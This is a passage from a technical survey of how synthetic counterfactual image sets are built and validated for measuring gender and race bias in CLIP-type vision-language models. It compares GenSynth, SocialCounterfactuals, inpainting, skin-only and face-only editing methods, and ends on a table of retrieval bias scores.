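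The studies of training data have a similar gap. Girrbach and colleagues show that a word that accompanies men in LAION ends up closer to men in the model. They can't tell from this what the model would have learned from different data, because all the models they tested learned from data with much the same imbalances.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, which more photographs can't settle. How much of a model's response counts as gender bias depends on whether the skirt is treated as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Anyone building a contrast set has to make that choice for every image when deciding which pixels to change.

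## How synthetic contrast sets are made

When an image generator replaces a person in a photograph, letting it redraw a large area can give the new person natural-looking hair, build and clothes, but the generator may also change a tie or remove a toothbrush. Limiting it to a small area keeps the tie unchanged but may leave a man in the dress of the woman he replaced. Generators also often leave out part of what was requested or distort a hand, so most dataset builders need a rule for choosing among the results.

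### From one COCO photograph to a contrast set

Smith and colleagues made their contrast sets from COCO with a method they call GenSynth. It uses the 11,541 training photographs in which COCO marks exactly one person and the captions make the gender clear. One caption they print is "The woman brushes her teeth in the bathroom." Its photograph qualifies if she is the only person in it and the other four captions contain no masculine words.

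COCO supplies a box around the woman. GenSynth crops the photograph to this box and gives only the crop to InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-based editor, because editing whole photographs gave worse results with more invented content. The editor receives four feminine instructions (make this person more feminine, make this person look like a woman, turn this person into a woman, and convert this into a woman) and their masculine counterparts. It applies each one at guidance scales of 9.5 and 15, which set how strongly the text influences the edit. A low scale sometimes leaves the person unchanged and a very high one makes the image look unnatural, so using two gives the filter more to choose from. This produces 16 edited crops, eight of which should show a woman and eight a man.

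Redrawing a woman as a woman, as well as a man, keeps a model from simply telling a real photograph from an edited one. If the set paired a real woman with a synthetic man, the model could tell the two apart by the traces that editing leaves. Editing both images puts traces in both, though probably not equally, because turning her into a man takes a bigger change.

Next, the filter compares the edited crops with real ones. CLIP's image encoder turns every real and edited crop into a vector, and for each edited crop s the filter finds the K crops whose vectors lie closest. It then calculates

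P_R(s) = (real crops among the K nearest) / K

P_G(s) = (crops of the target gender among the K nearest) / K

and accepts s only if

P_R(s) > τ_R and P_G(s) > τ_G

with K = 50, τ_R = 0.08 and τ_G = 0.5. An edited crop therefore needs at least 5 real neighbours, as a check on realism, and at least 26 neighbours of the gender it should show.

The threshold of five real neighbours out of 50 is stricter than it sounds, because there are 16 edited crops for every real one. If all the crops enter the comparison together, real crops make up only a seventeenth of the pool, so an edited crop would have about three real neighbours on average even if real and edited crops were perfectly mixed. The threshold therefore selects edits from the parts of the pool where real crops are unusually common.

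A photograph enters the dataset only if at least one male and one female edit pass. If three of the eight female edits and one of the eight male edits pass, GenSynth picks one of the three female edits at random, takes the only male edit, and pastes each crop into its own copy of the photograph. The two images are identical outside the box, but the editor may have also changed the toothbrush, the sleeve or the wall inside it. If a mirror outside the box reflects the woman in the original photograph, it will still show a woman in the male version.

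GenSynth also changes the captions, swapping words along the rows of a table, such as man/woman/person and he/she/they. In one example, the female image keeps its caption, the male image should get "The man brushes his teeth in the bathroom", and the neutral version, which serves as the search query in the bias test, is "The person brushes their teeth in the bathroom." The printed table pairs "her" with "him" and "them", which would instead give "The man brushes him teeth". Since the neutral caption in the paper has "their", presumably either the program treats possessives separately or someone corrected the example.

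The filter kept 3,973 of the 11,541 photographs, about a third, giving 7,946 images. It tends to favour simple scenes, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so the remaining photographs aren't a random sample. Men and women are balanced within every remaining scene, but the mix of scenes differs from COCO's.

The result also depends on the filter's encoder. When Smith and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, and adjusted the thresholds, only 571 photographs passed. They found DINO much better at separating real crops from edited ones. An accepted image is therefore one that resembles real photographs as measured by a particular encoder. CLIP is an awkward choice because it is also one of the models under test, so the filter may remove the images that would have produced unusual scores.

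### Drawing the whole set from text

Howard and colleagues start with captions rather than a photograph. They build each caption from an opening phrase, two attributes and an occupation, as in "a photo of an Asian female doctor". The two attributes are of different kinds, drawn from six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (such as being old or tattooed). With 260 occupations and four opening phrases, this gives 54,080 captions. They group these into sets that share an occupation and an opening phrase. Each set has 12 captions for race and gender, 10 for physical characteristics and gender, or 30 for physical characteristics and race.

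Stable Diffusion must then generate 12 images of a doctor that differ only in the doctor's race and gender. Without further constraints, the room would change too. Howard and colleagues prevent this with Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that uses the generator's cross-attention maps. At each denoising step, the generator computes a map for every word in the prompt, recording how strongly that word influences each part of the image. The map for "doctor" largely determines where the doctor stands. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the maps from one image in another, so the layout stays the same when "Asian" becomes "Black" in the prompt. The technique originally produced pairs of images, and Howard and colleagues extended it to generate a whole set at once.

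A setting called p controls how many of the steps share their maps. More sharing keeps the images alike but can block changes that need a different structure, such as a heavier build, while less sharing allows those changes but lets the background change too. No single value suits every caption, so the researchers drew p at random between 0.1 and 0.9 and made 100 versions of each set. This produced 312,000 sets and 5,408,000 images, which they then put through three filters.

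| Stage | Sets remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated | 312,000 |
| After the CLIP similarity filter | 21,359 |
| After the filter for unsafe content | 21,116 |
| After the attribute filter | 13,824 |

The similarity filter removes 93% of the sets. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 between each image and its caption, and of more than 0.2 between every two images in the set. The caption requirement probably accounts for most of the removals, because 0.2 is a very low threshold for two images. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) measured an average similarity of 0.43 between real web photographs of men, using another CLIP-type model. If Howard and colleagues' version of CLIP behaves similarly, two pictures can easily exceed 0.2 without showing the same scene. The shared maps would then keep the backgrounds alike, with little help from the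 filter.

The unsafe-content filter is an image classifier trained to recognise material such as nudity, and it removes about 1% of what is left. The attribute filter also uses CLIP. For gender, CLIP classifies each image as "a male person" or "a female person", and the filter counts how often the label matches the caption. It does the same for race and physical characteristics. A set stays only if each count reaches a threshold, which Howard and colleagues chose to agree with their own judgements on 100 randomly selected sets of each kind. They made 104,000 sets of each kind before filtering.

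| Kind of set | Images per set | Correct on gender, at least | Correct on race, at least | Correct on physical characteristic, at least | Sets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 12 | 9 | – | 7,936 (7.6%) |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 10 | 10 | – | 5 | 5,052 (4.9%) |
| Physical characteristic and race | 30 | – | 13 | 8 | 836 (0.8%) |

CLIP has to recognise gender in every image, which is the strictest rule. The rule for physical characteristics is far looser, and a set of 30 images can stay in the dataset if CLIP identifies the characteristic in only eight. Each of the five characteristics appears in six images, so a classifier that gave the same answer every time would get six right. CLIP's errors may reflect its weakness at recognising these traits more than any fault in the pictures, given how the researchers chose the thresholds, but the labels for physical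 characteristics are less trustworthy than those for gender.

The final dataset has 170,832 image-caption pairs and covers 158 of the original 260 occupations. Howard and colleagues also tried to make contrast sets for religion and 63 personality traits but gave up on both. Stable Diffusion was poor at depicting traits such as helpfulness. Its images of Christians, atheists and agnostics were almost identical, and where images did differ by religion, the main difference was the person's race, so the contrast sets would have varied race rather than religion.

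### Masking people and painting in others

Inpainting holds the background in place more firmly than shared attention maps do.

*They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses inpainting on generated scenes. The language model LLaMA 70B first generates about 8,300 captions for roughly 270 professions. It is instructed to include the equipment, tasks and surroundings usual for each job, and a typical result is "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup." A program then removes any words for gender or race. The images keep these neutral captions, so "he" doesn't have to be changed to "she" later.

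For each caption, the image generator SDXL Turbo draws three base images. Randomly chosen details in the prompt, such as the camera shot, nationality, age, gender, skin colour, body type and hair, vary the scenes and people. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a category, then marks the hair, face, arms and legs. Another generator, SDXL, fills in the marked areas four times, each time with a different person based on randomly chosen details, while the clothes, tools and setting stay the same. The 8,300 captions, with three base images each and four versions of each base image, produce about 100,000 images. A companion set of similar size covers words other than professions.

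Abdel Magid and colleagues found that asking for a "male CEO" or a "female CEO", instead of a "CEO", reduces the effect of the generator's stereotypes. They also give the generator a list of things to avoid, including makeup and jewellery, and weight the random choice of details slightly towards minority groups.

The algorithm has no step that rejects a finished image, so the generator's failures stay in the dataset. It also doesn't ensure that every scene gets a person from each group. If a kitchen gets four new people, each with an even chance of being a woman, there is a one in eight chance that all four will be the same gender. The dataset as a whole can still be roughly balanced, which may be good enough for training, but a test that compares a man and a woman in the same kitchen needs both.

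Keeping the clothes fixed resolves the question of whether a skirt belongs to the person or to the surroundings. All four replacements wear whatever the base person wore, so clothing can't be used to predict gender within a scene. However, some combinations of person and clothing may look odd. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that clothing and pose can stand in for protected attributes.

Hirota and colleagues made the opposite choice in their 2024 study of resampling and redrew the whole person, including clothes. They had an ethical reason to replace people completely, because the photographs were real and nobody in COCO had agreed to let researchers alter their appearance. The method masks the largest person, and also the second largest if that person's box covers more than 55,000 pixels (about 235 by 235). It leaves smaller bystanders unchanged.

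The prompt is the photograph's caption, with the gender word swapped where necessary. For each gender, the inpainting model produces 30 versions, ten at each of three guidance scales (7.5, 9.5 and 15). Hirota and colleagues then score every version x′ against its prompt t and the original photograph x:

prompt match = cosine similarity of x′ and t, according to CLIP

object consistency = F1(objects detected in x′, objects detected in x)

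colour fidelity = 1 / ‖x′₁₄ − x₁₄‖

The F1 score is 1 when an object detector finds the same objects in both images, and falls when objects disappear or new ones appear. For colour, the method shrinks both images to 14 × 14 pixels, so that only broad patches of colour remain, and measures the distance between them as the square root of the summed squared differences (written with double bars). When the generator replaces a man with a woman, giving her a handbag he didn't have lowers object consistency, and dressing her in brighter colours lowers colour fidelity.

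The method ranks the 30 versions on each score, adds up the three ranks and keeps the version with the lowest total:

j* = the version j with the smallest r_prompt(j) + r_object(j) + r_colour(j)

A version that ranks first on prompt match but 20th on objects and 15th on colour has a total of 36, so it loses to one that ranks eighth on all three, with a total of 24. Hirota and colleagues cover skin tone in a separate dataset of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. There they drop the colour score because it would penalise the change they want.

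Unlike GenSynth's thresholds, ranking always selects an image. Hirota and colleagues therefore keep every scene, including crowded or difficult ones that a threshold might remove, but if all 30 versions are bad, the least bad one goes into the dataset. Their COCO training set has 28,487 photographs with a clear gender word in the captions, so one image of a man and one of a woman for each makes 56,974 images.

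A mixed dataset keeps each original photograph and adds a synthetic version only for the other gender. Because COCO shows more men than women, most of the synthetic images show women. This creates a new spurious correlation between an image looking synthetic and the person in it being a woman.

### Smaller edits: skin and faces

When a generator redraws the whole person, it also redraws the clothes, which can introduce stereotypes. Hirota and colleagues try to detect these after generation, while Sirotkin and colleagues try to prevent them by letting the generator redraw only bare skin.

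One network finds the pixels that belong to people (M_p) and another finds skin (M_s). The final mask is the overlap,

M = M_p ∩ M_s

widened slightly to allow for errors at the edges. The paper prints ∪, the sign for a union, but its text describes an intersection, and a union would include the clothes. An inpainting model called BrushNet then fills the mask, with a prompt that says only "A photo of a woman" or "A photo of a man". The short prompt is deliberate, because words with cultural associations can trigger a generator's stereotypes. A program edits the caption, and its word list goes beyond GenSynth's to include words that imply gender, such as "king" and "actress". Neutral words such as "artist" stay the same.

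This process is simple enough to run on a very large scale. It consists of masking, inpainting and editing the caption, with no filtering afterwards. Sirotkin and colleagues applied it to Conceptual Captions, the collection of web photographs that Garcia and colleagues audited. About 2.1 million of the images were still online, and 606,041 of those contained people. Sirotkin and colleagues made a male and a female version of each, for a total of 1,212,082 images.

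The edit redraws only skin, so hair, clothes and build stay as they were in the original photograph. A woman with long hair and a dress becomes a man with long hair and a dress. A skier in goggles and a balaclava would have hardly any skin to redraw, so the two versions would differ in little except their captions. Because one prompt applies to all the skin in the picture, everyone in a group photograph gets the same gender, and a photograph of a husband and wife becomes one of two men or two women.

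In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) change only the face. They picked by hand eight photographs with clearly visible faces for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). They then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit each photograph into ten versions, covering five races and two genders, which gave 480 images in a dataset called FOCUS. Smith and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder version as a baseline for GenSynth, pasting a random face of the target gender over the original.

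Each edit uses the same long instruction, with only the target group changed. It requires the editor to preserve the background, camera angle, body, posture, clothing, expression, approximate age and lighting, and to avoid caricature. Hairstyle and accessories may change if the new face would otherwise look wrong. This avoids some of the odd combinations that come from keeping the original hair, but the editor then determines which hair goes with a Black woman or a White man.

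The editor produces a whole new image, with no mask to restrict its changes, and could alter the background as well as the face, so Chen and colleagues had to check the results. They measured how much each image had changed inside and outside the face. For some of the images, they also used GPT-4o, a generative vision-language model, to label the person's apparent race and gender, and they used a vision-language model to look for changes of expression. With only 48 original photographs, they could also choose every scene themselves, which would be impractical for 606,041.

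### Adding a person to an empty scene

An image edited to replace a person usually keeps something of the original person, such as the pose or the outfit. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) avoid this by starting with scenes that have nobody in the foreground. They wanted to know whether the apparent race of someone in a photograph affects models' guesses about where it was taken. They chose 329 real photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven parts of the world.

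The image editor FLUX.2 adds a person to each scene, using a photograph of the person's face and a prompt. The faces come from FairFace. The researchers excluded anyone under 20 and hand-picked ten good photographs for every combination of race, gender and age group. Each scene has 28 versions, which show a man and a woman from each of seven racial groups, once with no instruction about clothing and once with clothes commonly associated with that group.

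Because clothing is a separate variable, the researchers can compare the versions to see how much difference the clothes make. The comparison is imperfect because the image editor may add stereotypical clothes even when the prompt doesn't mention clothing.

Niccoli and colleagues also handle failures differently. A generative vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, checks each image for missing or duplicated limbs, extra faces, poor blending, and people who are absent or too small. If it detects a fault, the edit is rerun from different random noise, up to 100 times. This keeps difficult scenes that GenSynth would drop, and it sets a minimum standard, which a ranking does not. But the check covers only the inserted person. FLUX.2 can also alter the background, and Niccoli and colleagues measured changes there. The 329 scenes and their 9,212 edited versions add up to the 9,541 images they report,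 so every version seems to have been included in the dataset.

### The methods compared

A dataset's image count can overstate its variety. FOCUS has 480 images of 48 scenes, and GenSynth has 7,946 images of 3,973 scenes. The entries for what stays fixed describe what each method is designed to preserve, but only a mask or a pasted crop enforces it.

| Method | Starting image | Meant to stay fixed | Redrawn | Attributes varied | Size |
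|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, GenSynth | Real (COCO) | Everything outside the person's box | The crop inside the box | Gender | 7,946 images of 3,973 scenes |
| Howard and colleagues, SocialCounterfactuals | None, drawn from text | Layout and background, through shared attention maps | The whole image | Race, gender and physical characteristics, in pairs | 170,832 image-caption pairs in 13,824 sets |
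| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Generated | Clothes, tools and background | Hair, face, arms and legs | Gender, race or nationality, skin colour, age, body type, hair | About 100,000 profession images of 25,000 scenes, plus about 100,000 others |
| Hirota and colleagues, 2024 | Real (COCO and another collection, OpenImages) | Everything outside the mask | One or two whole people, with their clothes | Gender or skin tone, separately | 56,974 images of 28,487 scenes (COCO, gender) |
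| Sirotkin and colleagues | Real (Conceptual Captions) | Clothes, hair and background | Bare skin | Gender | 1,212,082 images of 606,041 scenes |
| Chen and colleagues, FOCUS | Real, picked by hand | Body, clothes, pose, expression and background | The face, and hair if necessary | Race and gender together | 480 images of 48 scenes |
| Niccoli and colleagues, GeoBiaset | Real, with nobody in the foreground | The scene | A whole person, added to the scene | Race, gender and clothing | 9,541 images of 329 scenes, originals included |

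## Whether the edits change only what they should

Every method above aims to change the person and keep the scene. Testing this takes two checks: whether each image shows the intended gender or race, and whether anything else changed. Most published figures come from the first check, because an annotator or a program can judge gender or race from a single image. Fewer researchers have compared the rest of the picture, and the edits do worse on that check.

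### Does the right person appear?

Smith and colleagues used CLIP to label the people in the GenSynth images as male or female. The label matched the intended gender for 83.9% of the edits before filtering and 95.5% after, when a third of the photographs remained. It matched for 67.9% of the images from their face-swap baseline.

The researchers also tested whether an edited image still fitted its caption. They added each image to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and used CLIP to search the collection with the image's caption. The right image came first in 22.4% of searches before filtering and 29.2% after it, against 30.9% for unedited photographs and 19.0% for face swaps. CLIP also did the filtering, so the filtered images were bound to score well, though the filter probably does remove many bad edits.

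Howard and colleagues inspected 1,200 images from their race-and-gender sets, 100 for each of the 12 combinations, before applying the last of their three filters. The occupation, gender and race were all correct in 90.8% of the images. In 5.2% they couldn't tell the person's gender, usually because the person faced away from the camera, and in 1.0% the person was out of frame or out of focus. The generator failed to draw the intended woman in 2.2% of the images and the intended man in 0.8%. They found no errors of race. After the last filter, the share of correct images rose to 97.5% (99% for men and 96% for women).

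The percentages for missing women and men are shares of all 1,200 images, half of which were meant to show women and half men. Of the 600 meant to show a woman, 27 (4.5%) did not, compared with 10 of the 600 meant to show a man. Twelve of those 27 were among the 100 images meant to show Middle Eastern women, while all 100 images meant to show Middle Eastern men did show a man.

If errors were independent, an error rate of 2.5% per image would leave about 74% of the filtered 12-image sets free of errors. Before the last filter, the share would be about 31%. The real shares are probably higher, because a camera angle that hides the face in one image is likely to hide it in the other 11 too.

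| Images | Judge | What had to match | Before filtering | Final images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, face swap | CLIP | Gender | – | 67.9% |
| Smith and colleagues, GenSynth | CLIP | Gender | 83.9% | 95.5% |
| Howard and colleagues | The researchers | Occupation, gender and race | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Hirota and colleagues, 2024 | Crowd workers | Gender | 94% | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues, FOCUS | GPT-4o | Race and gender | – | 97.9% |

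Apart from face swapping, all of these methods usually produce a person of the intended gender or race.

### How much of the rest stays the same

The best evidence from human raters on whether edits change the rest of the picture comes from the 2024 study by Hirota and colleagues, who redrew whole people, including their clothes. Crowd workers compared each of 300 original photographs with an edited version and said whether the person's clothes and any objects the person was holding or touching differed significantly. They then answered the same question about colours.

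When the researchers picked one of the 30 edited versions at random, only 9% of the images passed on clothes and objects, and 7% on colours. With all three of their ranking scores in use, 57% passed on clothes and objects and 46% on colours. That is a big improvement, but in more than 40% of the selected images the person still wore or held something clearly different. (A different shirt may be acceptable to someone who counts clothing as part of the person. A missing phone is harder to excuse.)

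Oddly, more images passed on clothes and objects with the colour score alone (52%) than with the object-detector score alone (36%). Perhaps an edit that keeps the same colours in the same places usually keeps the same clothes too.

These edits were meant to change only gender, so skin tone should also have stayed the same. The workers chose the same shade for the original and the edited person in 18% of cases without the ranking and 29% with it. Even perfect edits would score below 100%, because people often disagree about the skin tone in a single photograph, but 29% still looks low.

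Chen and colleagues changed only faces and measured how much the pixels differed between images made from the same photograph. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. They conclude that the edits are concentrated on the face, which is true per pixel, but the face is a small part of most photographs. If it fills a tenth of the picture, the total change outside it (0.9 × 0.022 = 0.020) is larger than the total change inside (0.1 × 0.141 = 0.014). Some of the change outside will be in the hair, which the method was allowed to alter, and some will be faint noise from redrawing the whole image. The averages can't separate this noise from unintended edits, such as a changed collar.

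The editor also changed some expressions, although it was instructed to preserve them. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to label each face as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the images, the label differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. Most photographs had no such differences. When the researchers removed the images that differed and repeated a test of which person looked safer to approach, the groups ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94).

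Sirotkin and colleagues compared the realism of their skin-only edits with that of other datasets. One of their measures, FID, compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike. Against real images from Conceptual Captions, their edits scored 17.0, Le and colleagues' COCO-Counterfactuals scored 39.3, and SocialCounterfactuals scored 54.9. This comparison favours the skin-only edits because they are Conceptual Captions images with some skin repainted, whereas the other two datasets show different scenes.

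They also tried three programs that score images roughly as people would rate them. All three scored SocialCounterfactuals higher than real photographs, though one did so by a very small margin. Such programs may be measuring how attractive a picture is, and they are little use for finding editing faults. Some faults in the skin-only edits are easy to see. The faces of people lying down can come out distorted, and the inpainting model occasionally adds a digital camera to the scene, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

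### Stereotypes from the generator

If a generator gives women pink clothes or men beards whenever it changes someone's gender, the contrast set varies clothes and beards along with gender. Smith and colleagues mention that their editor might do either, but they did not count how often it does.

Howard and colleagues found a clearer case when they examined their images by occupation. A "football player" plays American football when the caption specifies a White, Black or Latino person, and soccer when it specifies an Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern one. They suspect this happens because "football" means soccer in many countries. In the images they looked at, Stable Diffusion also failed to draw a male midwife or maid of any race, though it drew women as police officers and handymen without difficulty. In pictures of hairdressers and barbers, it often applied the race in the caption to the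 client.

Other stereotypes distort the comparison less. Most of the computer programmers wear glasses, and the farmers of every race have darker skin than people in other jobs. These stereotypes affect every member of a set alike, so they don't create a difference between a man and a woman, but they do make the dataset's programmers and farmers less varied.

Restricting the edit to bare skin prevents it from adding pink clothes, but Sirotkin and colleagues still found makeup on women and beards on men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators from Google and OpenAI, reports that cosmetic styling changes measured skin tone, particularly for women. A pair of images meant to differ in gender could therefore also differ in skin tone.

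Of the remedies above, such as short prompts and lists of things to avoid, only the ranking that Hirota and colleagues used has a before-and-after comparison based on human evaluation, which showed the rise from 9% to 57%.

### Clues left from the original person

Smaller edits leave more of the original person in place. The face-swap baseline suggests how much this can matter. Suppose that half of its images gave a person a new face of the same gender, and that CLIP labels those as accurately as it labels real photographs, 93.6% of the time. To reach the overall figure of 67.9%, it must then have been right on only about 42% of the images in which the new face had the other gender. In other words, CLIP would have gone by the hair, clothes and build more often than by the face. (Clumsily pasted faces may also have been hard to recognise.)

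Chen and colleagues tested for the same problem in FOCUS, where the face changes but the body and clothes don't. They asked models to guess each person's salary and split the images by whether the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed. The guesses were higher for male faces in both groups, by 11.2% where the genders matched and by 14.8% where they didn't. If the men's suits and builds had been raising the guesses, the gap should have been larger in the matching images, where male faces were on male bodies. It was smaller, so the original clothing doesn't seem to explain the result, at least for salary.

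One remedy is to redraw more of the person. GenSynth alters the body and clothing as well as the face, and even its unfiltered images matched the intended gender far more often than face-swapped images did. But a larger edit can introduce more of the generator's stereotypes and leave more traces of editing.

### Simple scenes and typical-looking people

Smith and colleagues' results suggest that their filtering favours simple scenes, though they don't measure how strongly. Edited images from the few scenes that passed the DINO version of the filter came first in 33.7% of caption searches, compared with 30.9% for unedited photographs. Editing is unlikely to make a photograph fit its caption better, so the surviving scenes were probably easier than average to begin with.

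The edited people who pass the filter are probably also easier to classify by gender. CLIP correctly identified the gender of 95.5% of the edited people in GenSynth and 93.6% of the real people in COCO. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the real photographs include all the scenes that the filter dropped. Still, a filter that accepts an edited woman only if most of the images nearest to her show women will tend to reject women with short hair and loose coats.

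Sirotkin and colleagues used a CLIP-type model to measure how similar images of the same gender are to one another. The average similarity was 0.43 for real men and 0.50 for real women, 0.53 and 0.59 for their own skin-only edits, and 0.65 and 0.67 for SocialCounterfactuals. The SocialCounterfactuals averages are higher partly by design, because each of its sets repeats one scene many times. The skin-only edits don't repeat a scene within a gender and weren't filtered, so the generator itself seems to make people look more alike.

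The filters also removed 102 occupations from SocialCounterfactuals. One filter requires CLIP to classify gender correctly in all 12 images of a set, so a set of midwives is unlikely to pass when the generator doesn't produce male midwives. The occupations with the strongest stereotypes are therefore among the most likely to be removed, even though they matter most for studying stereotypes.

Ranking the edits, as Hirota and colleagues did, or rerunning the faulty ones, as Niccoli and colleagues did, avoids this loss.

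### When CLIP filters the images that test CLIP

If CLIP tends to misclassify women in hard hats as men, a filter based on CLIP will remove edited images of women in hard hats. Testing CLIP on the remaining images then won't reveal this error.

Replacing the filter gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. When Smith and colleagues filtered with DINO, CLIP's labels matched the intended gender for 87.4% of the images instead of 95.5%. Circularity explains only part of the difference, because they also used a looser gender threshold with DINO (more than 40% of neighbours instead of more than 50%).

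Sirotkin and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They asked a CLIP-type model trained on LAION to identify the gender of people in three collections.

| Images | Men identified correctly | Women identified correctly | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.4% | 92.8% | 14.4 |
| Skin-only edits, no filter | 92.3% | 97.2% | 5.0 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, filtered with CLIP | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

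The model makes many more mistakes with men than with women in real photographs, but on SocialCounterfactuals it looks almost perfectly fair. The filter had already discarded every race-and-gender set in which CLIP got anyone's gender wrong, so few images remained that a similar model would misclassify. Sirotkin and colleagues present the table as evidence for their own edits, which come closer to the result for real photographs. But those edits also hide about two-thirds of the gap between men and women, even without a filter. Beards and makeup may make the edited people easier to classify. Another possible reason is that the method makes everyone in a group photograph the same gender, which removes the ambiguous cases.

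The effect on search tests is harder to predict. Filtering with CLIP could raise the measured bias, because CLIP's search results might favour one gender more when the gender of the people pictured is obvious to the model. CLIP's MaxSkew@25 was higher on the images filtered with CLIP (0.23) than on those filtered with DINO (0.15), but the two collections differ greatly in size and content, so the filter may not be the only cause. Even so, the difference of 0.08 between the collections is larger than the differences among the five models that Smith and colleagues compared, which scored within 0.02 of one another on each collection.

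Howard and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have introduced bias into their dataset. They respond that filtering with CLIP raised accuracy from 90.8% to 97.5%, and that training on the images made other models less biased, even when tested on real photographs. This is a reasonable defence of the images as training data, but not as test data, because the dataset could still lack the people whom CLIP gets wrong. Hirota and colleagues argue that their object and colour scores reduce CLIP's influence, which is plausible, since CLIP supplies only one of the three rankings and every scene is kept.

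DINO is the only replacement filter tried here, and it left too few scenes to be practical. Human checkers would be better, but Howard and colleagues considered them impractical for filtering 5.4 million images. With less work, people could check a random sample of the rejected images to see whether the filter was removing many good pictures of, for example, women in hard hats.

### Have newer editors fixed these faults?

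GenSynth's editor, InstructPix2Pix, dates from 2022, and current editors seem to have largely solved the problem of producing the requested person. Chen and colleagues made the FOCUS images with Gemini 3 Pro Image, and GPT-4o recognised the intended gender in every image in the sample it checked. CLIP did so for 83.9% of InstructPix2Pix's unfiltered edits, although the photographs and the judge were different.

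Unrequested changes are still common. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on celebrity portraits, using sequences of four instructions such as adding a hat or changing a hairstyle, and evaluated about a million images. Five of the editors, including Google's Nano Banana (the predecessor of the editor Chen and colleagues used), made between 14 and 28 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The sixth, Flux-Dev, made more than 60. For example, some editors turned the hair brown when told to give the person a bob.

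All six editors made more unrequested changes to dark-skinned men than to any other group, and most made more to older faces. Such an editor would add more noise to one side of a contrast set than to the other. However, a generative vision-language model counted the changes, and its descriptions of the images agreed with human ones only about 80% of the time, so some of the counted changes will be the model's errors. It also tracked only hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, so men may show more changes partly because they have beards and moustaches to alter.

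The other large audit concerns race. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Three editors applied 20 instructions to each portrait. None of the instructions mentioned race, gender or skin colour; one, for example, was to present the person as a senior executive. Two vision-language models scored the 5,040 results. Depending on the editor, 62–71% of the images had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72–75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of those of White people.

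The lightening is real, but these figures probably overstate it. Human raters scored 500 of the images on the same scale, where 3 means no change. Their averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the models' averages were between 3.46 and 3.64. People therefore saw roughly a third as much lightening, though they confirmed that the lightening differed by race.

In a separate test, Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors a man's and a woman's portrait together with each of 50 job descriptions. The results leaned towards the stereotypical gender for the job 84% of the time with FLUX.2 and 86% with Qwen-Image-Edit. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that repeated edits of wedding scenes from six countries with Qwen-Image-Edit mostly altered colours and ornaments, the kind of unlabelled detail that a contrast set needs to keep unchanged.

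None of these studies tested the edit that most contrast sets need, turning a man into a woman or the reverse while changing nothing else. They also left out InstructPix2Pix, so they can't show how much better the new editors are than it is. But they show that a current editor may change a person's skin or hair when the instruction concerns something else. Niccoli and colleagues added people to their scenes with FLUX.2, which had the highest scores for unwanted changes of race and gender in the audit by Seo and colleagues.

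Seo and colleagues tried to correct FLUX.2 by putting a description of the person's skin tone, features and hair before each instruction. They report that the score for race change, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The editor also carried out the requested edits less fully, by 0.43 points. The direction of the change is believable, but its size is inconsistent with FLUX.2's original average score of 1.62. That average could fall by at most 0.62 points, yet the reductions for the seven racial groups average 0.87. Perhaps the reductions come from a subset of worse cases.

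Repeating a study with a second editor is another safeguard. Chen and colleagues remade the images for 12 of their 48 photographs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and asked three models to guess salary and education again. The same gender came out ahead with both editors in only about 69% of the comparisons within occupations, averaged over models and questions, and the race gaps had the same direction in 75%. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the patterns don't depend on a single editor. Some of the disagreement must be chance, with so few photographs, but there is still too much of it to trust a finding about one occupation that rests on a single editor.

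## Testing models on contrast sets

A search engine that ignores the people in its images cannot favour men or women on a contrast set. Both versions of a scene match a neutral query equally well, so they appear together in the results.

### Five models on GenSynth

Smith and colleagues tested five CLIP-type models on the 7,946 GenSynth images and on the 3,973 photographs they were made from. Since 62.6% of the photographs show men, they also drew five samples of 2,970 photographs, each with equal numbers of men and women, and averaged the results.

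Two of the models are debiased versions of CLIP: CLIP-clip, from Wang and colleagues, and DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues trained on FairFace portraits.

| Ranker | Photographs, K = 25 | Equal numbers, K = 25 | GenSynth, K = 25 | GenSynth, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
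| OpenCLIP, 400M pairs | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 2B pairs | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Random (calculated) | – | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| Blind to the person (calculated) | – | – | 0.04 | 0.00 |

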